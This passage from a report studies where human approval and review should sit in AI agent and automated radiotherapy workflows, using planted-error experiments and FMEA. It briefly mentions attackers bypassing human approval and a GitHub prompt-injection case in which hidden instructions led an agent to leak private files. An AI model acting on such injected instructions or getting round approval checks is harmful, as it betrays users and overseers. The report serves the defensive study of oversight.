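Bryan and colleagues warned that the list was not exhaustive, and a year later Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes. Some reflect new technology, such as agents that operate a computer through its screen. The original list already included attackers getting around human approval, and Microsoft's testers exploited that failure more consistently than any other. Microsoft now advises companies to write each approval request from the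 underlying tool calls rather than the agent's description.

FMEA can also help decide which warnings from a running agent a person should read. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted FMEA's severity ratings for an agent that audits company documents. They ran the agent 220 times on synthetic documents, with one planted error in each of 100 runs. Automatic monitors produced 10,453 warnings. Based on the severity ratings, 243 of these (about 2 percent) went to people, and the rest were left to automated tracking.

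This saving is smaller than it looks, because 220 of the 243 warnings came from a quirk of the simulation, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents. The warnings also looked the same whether or not a run contained a planted error, so a person who read all 243 could not have told which runs did. The agent was treating every document as an invoice, and this fault masked everything else. Boston and colleagues conclude that a company should first use monitoring to find and repair such faults, and only then expect it to reveal individual mistakes. The severity ratings reduced the reading, but they could not make up for monitors that didn't respond to the planted errors.

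### A simpler rule

Many companies will be tempted to skip the analysis and require approval before any action that is irreversible, high-impact or uncertain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends a similar rule that also covers actions affecting people other than the user. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that it examined, only six made clear where the checkpoints were, while 40 made clear how the agent used its tools. Even a crude rule would therefore be more explicit about checkpoints than most published designs.

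*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to apply the rule. Software classifies actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It first refuses forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. This is Doshi and colleagues' scheme without the tier for required actions.

The rule needs no team or worksheet, and a developer can apply it to a general-purpose agent that nobody could analyze in full. It often puts oversight in a sensible place. For the refund agent, it requires approval before the database write, as the first calculation of losses did. For the calendar agent, it would hold every email for the user to review, because an email can't be taken back once it has been read. A user who read the email about Bob's meeting carefully might have caught the leak.

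It can be hard to tell which actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft ratings, and 67 were higher. Some apparent remedies also did new damage. For example, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since the agent's edit.

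A strict version of the rule can also stop useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested software that refuses an action unless it can work out an adequate way to reverse it, using six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the shop, they fell with five of the six models, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the software refused actions that a person might have approved. Still, customers often want something irreversible, so irreversibility is a better reason to ask a person for approval than to refuse.

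Other versions of the rule consider how likely an error is. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the estimated chance of an error by its consequences, and makes human approval an option only for actions that are irreversible or can only be compensated for. The result is close to the value of a check, but calculating that value also requires an estimate of how often the approver would notice the error. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that knowing whether an action is reversible helps determine only how strict a check should be, and doesn't help detect failures. For example, an approver who knows that an email can't be recalled still doesn't know to look for a medical appointment in it.

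### What the analysis adds

Hazard analysis can find failures in which the agent fails to do something it should. If the agent fails to notify Bob, there is no action for anyone to approve. The refund agent had the same problem when it closed requests without paying the refunds. A rule about irreversible actions would not have led the company to add the later review that could catch this.

An analysis can also reveal harm from a series of steps that each look harmless. Reading a calendar and emailing a colleague are both routine, but together they leaked the appointment. Doshi and colleagues cite a similar case on GitHub, where hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents in a public part of the site. Microsoft's testers also built chains in which no single step clearly called for review, although the combined result did.

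A simple rule can cover some of these sequences if it depends on what the agent has already done. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted how often each rule would have triggered a request for approval in 1,209 harmless runs and in 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action.

| Rule | Harmful actions held for approval, out of 29 | Requests in harmless runs |
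|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the most severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask according to reversibility, and about anything that could send data out after the agent has read some | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule held eleven more harmful actions than the second for only nine more requests. However, all eleven depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can pass on data in the address it visits. If web visits count as ordinary reading, the total of harmful actions held drops back to 18. The rule also produced about 1.6 requests per harmless run. At that rate, a company with 500 tasks a day would get nearly 800 requests, and a reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each would need more than six hours. No person took part in the test, so it does not show how many of the held actions a reviewer would have stopped.

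This is the nearest thing to a comparison, but none of the rules came from a hazard analysis. No published study seems to have placed checks on the same agent both by hazard analysis and by the simple rule, then measured the losses each set prevented. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. One team would place checks using HAZOP or STPA and another using the simple rule, with the same amount of reviewers' time for each. The researchers would then plant errors, including omissions and harmful sequences, and add up the losses from those that got through. The errors should come from real incidents, because the first team's analysis would already have found any error taken from its own worksheet.

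## Planted errors in radiotherapy: FMEA and human checks put to the test

Radiotherapy researchers have already run similar tests. Cancer clinics use FMEA to choose the checks a treatment plan must pass, and AI now does much of the planning. Researchers plant errors to find out how many the checks catch. They can't get this number from incident records, which leave out errors that went unnoticed.

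### From a scan to a treatment

Before radiotherapy, the patient lies in the treatment position for a CT scan, which produces a stack of images called slices. A radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge, prescribes a dose in units called grays. Staff then draw contours around the tumour and nearby organs on each slice. They add a margin of a few millimetres around the tumour because patients and organs move. Planning software works out beams that give the tumour and margin the full dose and spare the organs as far as possible. The beams meet at a point called the isocentre, and if it is in the wrong place, the machine treats the wrong tissue.

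The doctor reviews the finished plan, and a medical physicist checks it in a step called physics plan review before the first treatment. Radiation therapists then position the patient and operate the machine.

Software can now do most of the preparation. In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026) found that full automation cut preparation time from 87 minutes to about 9. The results were clinically acceptable for 86 percent of the 22 patients, but a doctor still had to review every plan.

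The longest series of studies concerns the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas is developing for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. A staff member uploads the CT scan and enters the prescription in a request form. Once staff have approved both, the software draws the contours and makes the plan. For some types of treatment, it pauses so that people can review the contours. The RPA's developers ran these studies themselves, though they published several unflattering results.

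### The 2019 analysis and its recommended checks

Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, applied FMEA to a version of the RPA for cervical cancer. Three physicists and a radiation oncologist divided the work into 30 steps, from the CT scan to the doctor's approval. The physicists listed 68 failure modes with 113 causes and scored each cause. They based some of the occurrence scores for software errors on tests with about 500 patients' scans and relied on their judgment for the rest.

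The developers had already designed some additional checks and used the FMEA to add more. In one type of check, a second program repeats a step by a different method and reports any disagreement. In another, software compares the plan with expected values. Guided questions direct people to details they should verify. The table shows four of the highest-ranked failures.

| Failure | Cause | RPN before the added checks | RPN with them |
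|---|---|---|---|
| Isocentre in the wrong place | Other markers on the patient's skin confuse the software | 504 | 315 |
| Beam has the wrong shape | Software error | 420 | 280 |
| Doctor does not review the plan thoroughly | Human error | 300 | 300 |
| Prescription left at its default value by mistake | Human error | 252 | 252 |

The team estimated that the added checks lowered the average RPN from 91 to 68. It judged how effective each check would be against each failure. It then assumed, without measuring, that a very effective check would miss 20 percent of the failures that had previously gone undetected, a moderately effective one 50 percent, and a somewhat effective one 80 percent.

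Neither a careless review by the doctor nor a wrong prescription got an additional check. Kisling and colleagues recommended training, automated checks, and thorough reviews by doctors and physicists. They thought reviewers could "readily" detect many human errors in an automated plan. They made an exception for a prescription wrongly left at its default value, which is harder to catch because it looks normal.

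### A checklist for reviewing finished plans

In *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans* (2022), Nealon, Court and colleagues used a later FMEA of the RPA to write a checklist, then tested it with planted errors. Eight physicists each reviewed ten automatically generated plans in their usual way. Five of the plans contained serious errors, such as treating the wrong side of the body. Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten other plans with similar errors, this time using a 90-item checklist.

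The physicists caught 27 of 40 errors (68 percent) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88 percent) with it. Everyone did the unaided review first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Most of the physicists found the checklist too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it on 14 trainee physicists. They randomly assigned the trainees to work with or without it, though some of the checklist group dropped out. The eight trainees without the checklist caught 21 of 40 errors (53 percent), and the six with it caught 21 of 30 (70 percent). With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

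The results for particular errors are more useful than the totals. Without the checklist, a quarter of the physicists noticed a dose that was too high or too low, but three quarters did with it. When the target didn't match the prescription, the checklist raised the physicists' detection rate from 50 to 100 percent. Among the trainees, nobody caught this error without the checklist and only one in six did with it. Even when a checklist reminds people to look at the target, they have to know what the right one looks like to catch the error.

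### Three approvals before the plan exists

Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, tested three approvals that staff give before the RPA makes a plan. They took seven errors from the FMEA, all of which had happened before and would at least have affected the patient's dose. They told participants that they were evaluating the system's usability and didn't mention possible errors.

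Four trainee oncologists compared ten request forms with the patients' prescriptions. All four caught a wrong dose, but two missed a wrong selection of lymph nodes. The trainees complained that the form squeezed the selections into one list, so the developers rearranged them by side of the body. Five new trainees then caught both errors. Ten catches out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26 percent, but the redesign required few resources and no additional reviewer.

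Five radiation therapists reviewed CT scans with three planted errors. Four caught all three. The fifth pointed out every error aloud and understood the risk, but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. The paper reports an average detection rate of 87 percent in its detailed results and 83 percent in its abstract. If only stopped errors count as caught, the rate was 12 out of 15, or 80 percent.

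The third approval was for contours. Physicists had to upload each patient's contours, match the contour names to the RPA's, and review a long document that showed every slice. The first physicist caught one of two errors, and the session revealed a software bug that hid changes to the contours. The researchers fixed the bug and started again with five patients. They had deleted ten slices of one patient's target contour, and none of the remaining three physicists noticed.

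Zero detections out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 63 percent, but the physicists' explanations make the result believable. They saw the approval mainly as a way to move the work along. Several said that contouring was not part of their clinical job and that they were not comfortable questioning the doctors' judgment. Nealon and colleagues concluded that the step had the wrong reviewers, because the physicists were not trained to judge contour quality. In the Dagstuhl seminar's terms, the physicists had causal power but not epistemic access. They still rated their confidence that they had done the task correctly at 4 out of 5.

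The developers decided not to rely on this approval as a check on contours, and to remind doctors to review contours carefully before approving the final plan. This makes the process depend more on the doctor's review, and the 2019 FMEA had given a failure of that review the worst possible detectability score. Software could also check for missing slices, which takes no clinical judgment.

Two FMEAs of the RPA omitted a failure that the teams could have foreseen, which was that nobody suitable was checking the contours. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) listed it three years after the hazard tests. Staff used four language models to suggest failures that the earlier analyses had missed, and kept 79 of 190 suggestions as new and meaningful. "No one designated to validate contours" had the third-highest RPN. The models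 may have learned of the problem from the published tests, but their suggestion was still a useful addition to the worksheet.

The hazard tests also let us compare the FMEA's detectability scores with what reviewers did. A high score means the failure is hard to notice.

| Planted error | Detectability score | Reviewers who caught it in the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lymph nodes on the request form | 2 | 2 of 4 |
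| Wrong prescription on the request form | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Isocentre in the wrong place | 3 | At least 4 of 5 |
| Wrong reference point on the CT scan | 5 | At least 4 of 5 |
| Slices missing from the target contour | 5 | 0 of 3 (after the restart) |
| CT scan cuts off part of the patient | 8 | At least 4 of 5 |

Half the reviewers missed the error expected to be easiest to notice, while at least four in five caught the one expected to be hardest. The samples are tiny. An FMEA team's scores may also account for later checks that could catch an error an approver misses, so the scores could be roughly right for the whole process but poorly predict how well a person will do at one step.

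### Wrong entries at the start, review at the end

In a newer prototype of the RPA for prostate cancer, the user enters the prescription and the margins, and the software generates the plan automatically. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether physicists notice a wrong entry when they review the finished plan.

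The researchers generated plans for 20 patients. The standard instructions called for 60 grays to the prostate and a margin of 4 millimetres at the back and 6 millimetres in every other direction. The researchers planted errors in five plans. One had a prescription of 66 grays, three had a margin of only 3 millimetres all round, and one had both. Five physicists reviewed the plans with the standard instructions but without the request forms.

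The physicists reviewed ten plans in the first phase and ten in the second. In the second phase, each target's name included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin", in case this helped.

Four of the five physicists caught the wrong prescription in the first phase, and three did so in the second. Court and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 80 percent, but these counts give at most 70 percent. Nobody questioned a correct prescription. The results for margins were much worse.

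| Reviewer | Wrong margins caught, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged as wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two physicists who did not comment on margins | 0 each | 0 each |
| Third physicist | 4 | 6 |
| Fourth physicist | 4 | 11 |
| Fifth physicist | 4 | 14 |

The fifth physicist caught all four errors but flagged 18 of the 20 plans. Someone who flagged 18 plans at random would catch all four 63 percent of the time, so this result is weak evidence of skill. The third physicist did much better than chance, but would still cause a lot of unnecessary work in a clinic where wrong margins are rare. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, this physicist would flag about 38 plans for every real error.

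A wrong margin is hard to notice at the end because the software bases the rest of the plan on it. The plans met their dose goals when measured against the targets the software had used, so a reviewer who checked only those results would have seen nothing wrong. But the median dose covering 98 percent of the prostate target fell from 59.0 grays to 56.2, below the required 57.0, when measured against the correct targets.

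To find the error, the physicists had to work out the margin from the plan. Two measured it on the screen, which is difficult because a margin is three-dimensional and some of the structures are small. Another redrew it with different software, but programs draw margins slightly differently, so correct plans could look wrong. Checking a prescription is much easier because the reviewer only compares two numbers.

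The words in the target names made no difference, perhaps because the physicists did not expect margins there. In a third phase, the researchers added a reference outline 5 millimetres from the target to the first ten plans, but this did not reduce the false alarms. One physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them, but only after learning that wrong margins were an issue.

Court and colleagues therefore want to prevent the error at the point where the user fills in the form. They are changing the RPA to supply each clinic's usual margins as defaults and to warn anyone who changes them. They have not yet tested these changes, and defaults can also lead to errors. Forgetting to change the default prescription was one of the highest-ranked failures in the 2019 FMEA.

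All five physicists worked at the same institution. The researchers withheld the request forms because they expected that many reviewers would not read them, but a physicist with the form might have caught a wrong margin by reading one line. A clinic that wants to keep its late review could therefore improve it by showing the original entries beside the plan.

Some FMEA teams had expected trouble with late review. In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues report that participants considered the points where people interact with the automation riskier than its technical parts, and worried that manual reviewers would struggle to recognize the automation's errors.

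### What one review catches, and what seven could catch

Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, examined incident reports from two clinics. They judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each of the 292 incidents that could have been most serious and 30 minor ones. Physics plan review could have detected 63 percent, and every other check less than half. A combination of seven checks could have detected 97 percent, and adding more did not help.

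These figures are upper limits because they count every error that a check could have detected, whether or not it would have. Later papers sometimes omit this caveat. Nealon and colleagues, for example, write in their checklist paper that the combined checks detected 97 percent of errors.

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors in radiation therapy*, show how far actual reviews can fall below that limit. They studied 356 potentially serious near misses that began before physics plan review at one institution. The review caught or could have caught 180 of them. Of those 180, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 of the 125, or 38 percent.

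Combined checks also look less effective at that rate. In Ford and colleagues' data, an average of four checks could have detected each serious incident. If four checks each had a 38 percent chance of catching an error and worked independently, about 15 percent of errors would get past all four. More would get through if the reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

Two years later, the same group (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018) planted 17 errors in six mock patient charts for *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*. At least six of eight physicists reviewed each chart. The physicists had 113 opportunities to catch an error and succeeded 67 percent of the time, but the rate varied greatly with the type of error.

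| Planted error | Detection rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in the images used to position the patient | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescription | 92% | 67–99% |
| Wrong isocentre in the planning software | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong set of CT images | 0% | 0–39% |

A clinic that knew only the average might rely on physics plan review to catch a wrong set of CT images, but it apparently needs another check for that error.

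The 38 percent from incident records and the 67 percent from the simulation do not necessarily conflict. Staff may correct an error during review without reporting it, which makes the rate in the records too low. The records also omit errors that nobody ever finds, which makes the rate too high. The simulation avoids both problems, but it had almost three errors per chart, and people may look harder when errors are common. *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan and Chart Review*, by Johnson, Schubert and colleagues, proposes training with simulated errors because a physicist may check several real plans before encountering a significant problem.

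### Testing detectability scores with two checks

A clinic can also estimate a detection rate from its ordinary work if it checks for the same error twice. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, explain how. Suppose an error occurs N times and each check catches a share p of the errors that reach it. The first check catches pN errors, and the second catches the same share of the remainder. If the first check catches N₁ errors and the second N₂, then

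p = 1 − N₂/N₁ and N = N₁² / (N₁ − N₂)

This method is related to capture-recapture, but the ecologist keeps the first catch of fish instead of putting it back. If the second catch is much smaller than the first, most of the fish are already out of the pond.

In 2,358 chart checks at Kim and colleagues' clinic, the first check caught eight dose calculation errors and the second caught two. The estimated detection rate for each check is 1 − 2/8 = 75 percent, and the estimated total is 64/6, or about 11 errors. About 6 percent (0.25 × 0.25) of such errors should get past both checks.

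Kim and colleagues compared these results with a national FMEA by Task Group 275 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The national experts' occurrence score implied that this error affects about 0.15 percent of plans, but the clinic's estimate was 0.5 percent, so Kim and colleagues concluded that the score was probably wrong for their clinic. The experts' detectability score implied that 2 percent of such errors go undetected. The clinic's figure was 6 percent, but ten recorded errors were too few to rule out the experts' figure.

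The 6 percent is uncertain because moving a single error from one check to the other changes it substantially. If the first check had caught nine errors and the second had caught one, only about 1 percent would escape both, while a split of seven and three would raise the figure to 18 percent. A clinic would need many more errors, or planted ones, to test the score properly.

The method also assumes that both checks are equally good and that the second reviewer doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first. If the second check is less thorough, it catches few errors, and the formula wrongly implies that the first check caught nearly all of them. Errors that neither check can detect, which may include the wrong set of CT images, go unrecorded.

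Kim and colleagues found that the first check in their clinic had caught every recorded case of a wrong target dose, and suggested that the clinic might drop this item from the second check. Before dropping it, the clinic could plant a few wrong doses to make sure that the second check had not been missing errors that got past the first.

Kim and colleagues give a single physics review the worst score on the detectability scale they used, 10, whether its detection rate is 38 or 67 percent. Before the added checks, the median score in the 2019 FMEA of the RPA was 5, which implies that only about 2 percent of failures go undetected. The two scores are not directly comparable because the 2019 team scored a clinic's usual checks together, but reducing undetected failures to 2 percent would take several such reviews that rarely miss the same errors.

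An example from Kim and colleagues also shows that similar RPNs can hide a large disagreement. Their clinic recorded even trivial contour flaws, and its data gave scores of 10 for both occurrence and detectability. With a severity of 2, the RPN would be 200. The national experts had more serious flaws in mind, and their scores of about 6 for occurrence, 5 for detectability and 6.2 for severity give an RPN of 186.

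### A national FMEA and 1,599 local incidents

Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes and incident reporting*, tested the same national FMEA in a different way. Ten physicists at Northwell Health in New York looked for the step in their own clinic that would catch each of the FMEA's 46 highest-risk failure modes. They found five that no step covered adequately, including poor communication about pacemakers, pregnancy and earlier radiotherapy. A smaller group then sorted 1,599 local incident reports, 710 of which were relevant, into the 46 failure modes.

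The five gaps accounted for only 38 of the 710 incidents. These failures may be rare, or staff may be especially careful with such patients. The count may also be low because staff are unlikely to report a failure that no step reliably catches, so it does not show that the gaps are harmless. The clinic still decided, sensibly, to strengthen its procedures for pacemakers and earlier treatment.

The most common incident, with 166 reports, was a missing record of whether a patient might be pregnant. Staff caught 164 of these at or before the CT scan. A company that ranked failures by number of reports would put this first, although the existing check was working well.

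At Northwell, doctors, physicists and planners also meet every day to review new prescriptions and contours before anyone makes a plan, an early check that many clinics lack. For the most common failures it was meant to catch, this meeting caught between 50 and 91 percent of the reported cases, including 61 of 83 wrong target doses. Physics plan review caught only 7 of 22 plans that were poorer than they should have been. The physicists' later check caught 14 of 16 plans for the wrong side of the body, but only 10 of 32 errors in the treatment beam settings.

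These figures support checking prescriptions early, but they do not prove that early checks are better in general. The early and late checks dealt with different kinds of failure, and a late reviewer sees only the errors that earlier reviewers missed. Riegel and colleagues also cite a blinded study in which weekly group review meetings, a common alternative to Northwell's daily ones, caught only 55 percent of planted errors.

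A clinic in Würzburg, Germany, checked its own FMEA after a year of treating patients with a system that uses AI to redraw contours and adjust the plan at each session. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff recorded 126 irregularities. The original analysis had covered many of them but not all. In one unexpected case, the target no longer fitted within the treatment field after the patient moved or the anatomy changed, and the software could not extend the field during the session.

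Thirteen of the 20 highest-ranked failures in the new analysis had not been in the original top 20. Some of the change came from a new scoring scale and from safeguards that had reduced earlier risks. But new workflow steps had also created risks, two of which ranked second and sixth. Both involved the record of delivered treatments. A company that adds a human check should therefore analyze the check as a new step with its own ways to fail.

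### Replacing a human check with software

An FMEA can also show which checks to move from people to software. Liu, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy*, ranked 101 items that physicists at Stanford checked in each plan. They judged that software could check 42 of them fully or partly, and began with those that had the highest RPNs or severity scores.

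Reported planning errors fell from an average of 16.1 percent of plans to 4.1 percent. A comparison of only the nine months before and after showed a smaller fall of 53 percent. Reports depend on what staff choose to record, but a small direct comparison also found fewer errors with the software. Physicists found five errors in ten plans that had not gone through it and one error in ten plans that had, and they reviewed the latter in about half the time.

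The Cleveland Clinic had a similar result when it combined automated checks with standard documents and checklists. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist method* (Xia, LaHurd et al., 2020) reports that errors fell from 3.4 to 1.5 percent of plans. Neither clinic can separate the effect of the software from that of other changes over the same period.

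Some checks still need a person. Liu and colleagues left the target contours to doctors because judging them takes clinical knowledge. But doctors may not judge them independently. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy of patients with bladder cancer?*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues found that the accuracy of doctor-supervised contours depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's draft.

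### Using planted errors in other AI pipelines

Radiotherapy is unusually well suited to these tests. Physicists review the same kind of plan over and over, so researchers can take errors from past incidents and expect similar ones to recur. Labelling data and paying invoices are similarly repetitive, but a large training run that happens twice a year is not, and an agent with many tools may give its reviewer a different task each time. A reviewer's detection rate for refunds might then be a poor predictor of how well they review calendar changes.

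Researchers in radiotherapy can also usually say what the right answer is. A margin of 3 millimetres is wrong if the instructions require 6. Some errors in other work are just as clear, such as a payment to the wrong account, but experts may disagree about which conclusions in an agent's market analysis are errors. A company could plant only clear mistakes, but reviewers might catch those far more often than subtle ones. Planted errors must also look natural. In *Intentional creation of suboptimal, realistic dose distributions*, Gay, Gronberg and colleagues developed ways to add flaws of a chosen size and location to radiotherapy plans, and experienced clinicians found the results realistic.

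The detection rates probably don't apply to AI pipelines. Physicists have years of specialist training, while a company may ask an employee with no database training to approve an agent's database commands. The reasons for the failures are more likely to apply elsewhere. In any field, employees will probably miss errors if they consider an approval a formality or can't see the original instruction. A company could show the customer's request beside the agent's proposed refund, so that the employee can compare two numbers, as the physicists did for prescriptions.

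A small test with planted errors can settle where a check belongs. For the refund agent, approval before the database write was the best place as long as approvers kept at least about 32 percent of their assumed skill, which means catching about 16 percent of wrong writes. Suppose the company plants 20 wrong writes in a copy of the database and approvers catch ten. The true detection rate is then probably between 30 and 70 percent, so the company can keep the check there, provided that approvers' detection of wrong accounts holds up equally well. The company should spread the planted errors thinly among ordinary requests, because approvers who expect an error in every batch may look harder than usual.

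## How well people catch the errors of AI agents

Several research groups have planted errors in the work of AI agents and counted how many of the errors reviewers caught. Detection rates range from about 5% to 75%. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in what the reviewers could see and how often they encountered errors.

### Approving one action at a time

The largest test concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode needs the user's permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. A classifier, a language model that checks each action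 before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment and might have read the requests more carefully if their own files had been at risk. But even if people rejected twice as many of these commands in real work, they would still approve almost three quarters of them.

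For the refund agent, approval before the database write was the best check only if approvers caught at least about 16 percent of wrong writes. At 13.6 percent, it would avert slightly less than the later review. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests refused only about 5 percent of the dangerous commands. At that rate the approval would avert about $2,900, less than the $3,333 it costs. (Both figures assume that approvers' detection of wrong accounts falls in proportion.)

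People did much better in an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Eighty volunteers each approved or refused twelve actions, half of which violated the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's data came from, much like the email that leaked the medical appointment.

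Each of four displays had 20 participants.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions refused | Legitimate actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence stated in a sentence or two | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

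Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the full log and 7 of 30 with the display that stated the consequence.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45 percent of unsafe actions, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test. Their only task was to judge requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary use. The volunteers' higher rates probably reflect what attentive reviewers can do rather than how typical users will perform.

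A fuller display also slows reviewers down, which matters when there are more requests than anyone can read. At the median speeds, a reviewer could judge about 221 short descriptions an hour, but only 108 requests with the consequence spelled out. If unsafe requests are spread evenly, reviewers with the short descriptions catch about a fifth more of them per hour, even though they catch a smaller share of the ones they see. The fuller display is more useful when something else has already reduced the number of requests.

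### Reviewing finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants ran tasks themselves and could edit the agent's plan, watch its browser and take over. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which six participants encountered, was that the agent estimated a child's ticket price it could not find. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

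In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary that the researchers had prepared by hand. They spotted 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and 65 percent with a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference.

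Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still read the wrong price, so seeing the steps can give people a reason to trust an answer they haven't checked. Without the steps, however, some participants found the specification hard to follow and went back to the agent's full record more often.

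The third study compared the ordinary interface with one that linked the specification to the record of steps. Participants who correctly identified an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent, and the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain came from no longer rejecting correct answers. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The new interface may have raised their confidence by showing a green check mark beside every requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong.

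Programmers were overconfident too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the supplied tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

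Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each person got.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.) The largest drop is between the first two rows. Almost everyone checked something, but many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

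A hazard analysis could show reviewers what to look for as well as where to look. A worksheet entry such as "refund not subtracted" almost describes the test to run. None of these studies gave reviewers a list of errors to look for, but the radiotherapy checklist drawn from an FMEA suggests that one could help.

### Checking plans and intermediate steps

A person can also check an agent's work partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses dynamic programming, the method for placing inspections on a production line, to decide when an agent should stop and ask the user to check. The program compares the time a check takes with the time the user and agent would spend finding an error later and redoing the work.

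In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5 percent less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred the intermediate checks. These checks reduced the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late.

Zhou and colleagues simulated agents that got each step right between 87.5 and 93 percent of the time. At 91 percent, about two thirds of twelve-step tasks contain an error, so stopping to check is often worthwhile. At 99 percent, only 11 percent do, and the best schedule would have fewer checks. They also assumed that a person who checks will notice the error, so their model can help schedule checks to save time, but it can't predict how many errors people would catch.

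There is less evidence about approving plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they seem to think harder about plans. But a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and many errors arise only after the agent has written its plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

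None of these studies compares plan approval, step approval and final review on the same planted errors. A company would need that comparison to fill in the detection rates for the refund agent.

### How developers oversee agents at work

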